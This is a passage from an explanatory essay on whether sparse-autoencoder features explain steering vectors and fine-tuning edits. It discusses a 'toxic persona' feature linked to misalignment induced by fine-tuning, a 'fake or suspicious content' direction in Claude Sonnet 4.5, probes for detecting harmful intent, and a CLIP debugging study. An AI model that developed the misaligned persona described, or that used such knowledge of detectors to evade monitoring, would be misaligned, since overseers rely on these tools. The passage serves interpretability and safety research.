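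When steering with the toxic persona feature, the explained vector and the applied vector are the same, as with the features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering in both directions is good evidence that the feature can control the behaviour, and comparing it with many other candidates makes it less likely that any feature would have had the same effect. But people most want an explanation of the edit that fine-tuning made, which changed the activations in many ways at once. The toxic persona feature is only part of that change, and other features also affected misalignment. A large reduction in misalignment from subtracting this feature is therefore evidence that the concept matters, but not that the misalignment is gone.

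### Are partial explanations useful?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* and gave sparse autoencoder (SAE) research a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Simple linear detectors trained on the raw activations did better than detectors built from a few SAE features. If SAEs find the concepts that a model really uses, the SAE detectors ought to have generalised well. The team argued that researchers should judge methods like SAEs by whether they beat simpler ones at a task that matters.

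Bhalla and colleagues apply a similar standard to edits. If a feature stands for references to Paris, increasing it should make the model refer to Paris while the text stays coherent. They tested this on four language models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 210 open-ended prompts, such as one asking for a favourite joke. For simple concepts, SAEs did worse than methods that read activations directly as words. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this partly to wrong feature labels. Edits made with any of these methods often made the text less coherent, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better.

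These are good reasons not to choose SAEs by default for detection or control. They don't settle whether a feature list helps explain an edit, because neither test involves explaining one. Success at steering can be the wrong standard, since an explanation that steers better than v has changed the edit. We should judge a feature list by whether people who have it predict v's effects better, or find v's faults faster, than people who don't.

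The best argument for partial explanations is that they can suggest things nobody thought to look for. A researcher must already have a contrast in mind to make a contrast vector. The SAE comparison in Claude Sonnet 4.5 put "fake or suspicious content" at the top of a list without anyone specifying it, and this was one of the two directions with the broadest effects in the longer conversations. The same lists contained features for JavaScript code, sexual roleplay and fragments of words, so people still had to decide which entries to pursue, though a wrong guess meant only an extra steering run.

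A partial explanation can also reveal errors. The space features in the wedding vector for GPT-2 XL exposed the padding, and removing them improved the edit even though the rest of the vector was still poorly understood.

Practitioners seem to use features in much this way when they can test them. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers as they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an image misled the model, and in the other, its guess at a person's job changed with the person's gender. The participants first saw only which features contributed to a prediction, and could then turn features up or down. All eight moved from inspecting the features to testing hypotheses about them, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded to these changes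 rather than on whether the explanation sounded plausible. Everyone did the two phases in the same order, so some of the shift may have happened because they were getting used to the tasks.

All eight participants corrected both failures, even when they hadn't identified the fault or the feature responsible. That is encouraging for repair, but it makes a successful repair weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. Participants also worried about ripple effects and whether a correction for one image would hold for others.

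A direct way to settle the dispute over steering vectors would be to give one group of engineers the feature list and another group the same amount of time with the model's edited answers, then ask both to predict side effects on new prompts. No one seems to have published such a comparison. Until someone does, the evidence supports using feature lists to decide what to test next, but the claim that an edit has no serious side effects must be based on test results.
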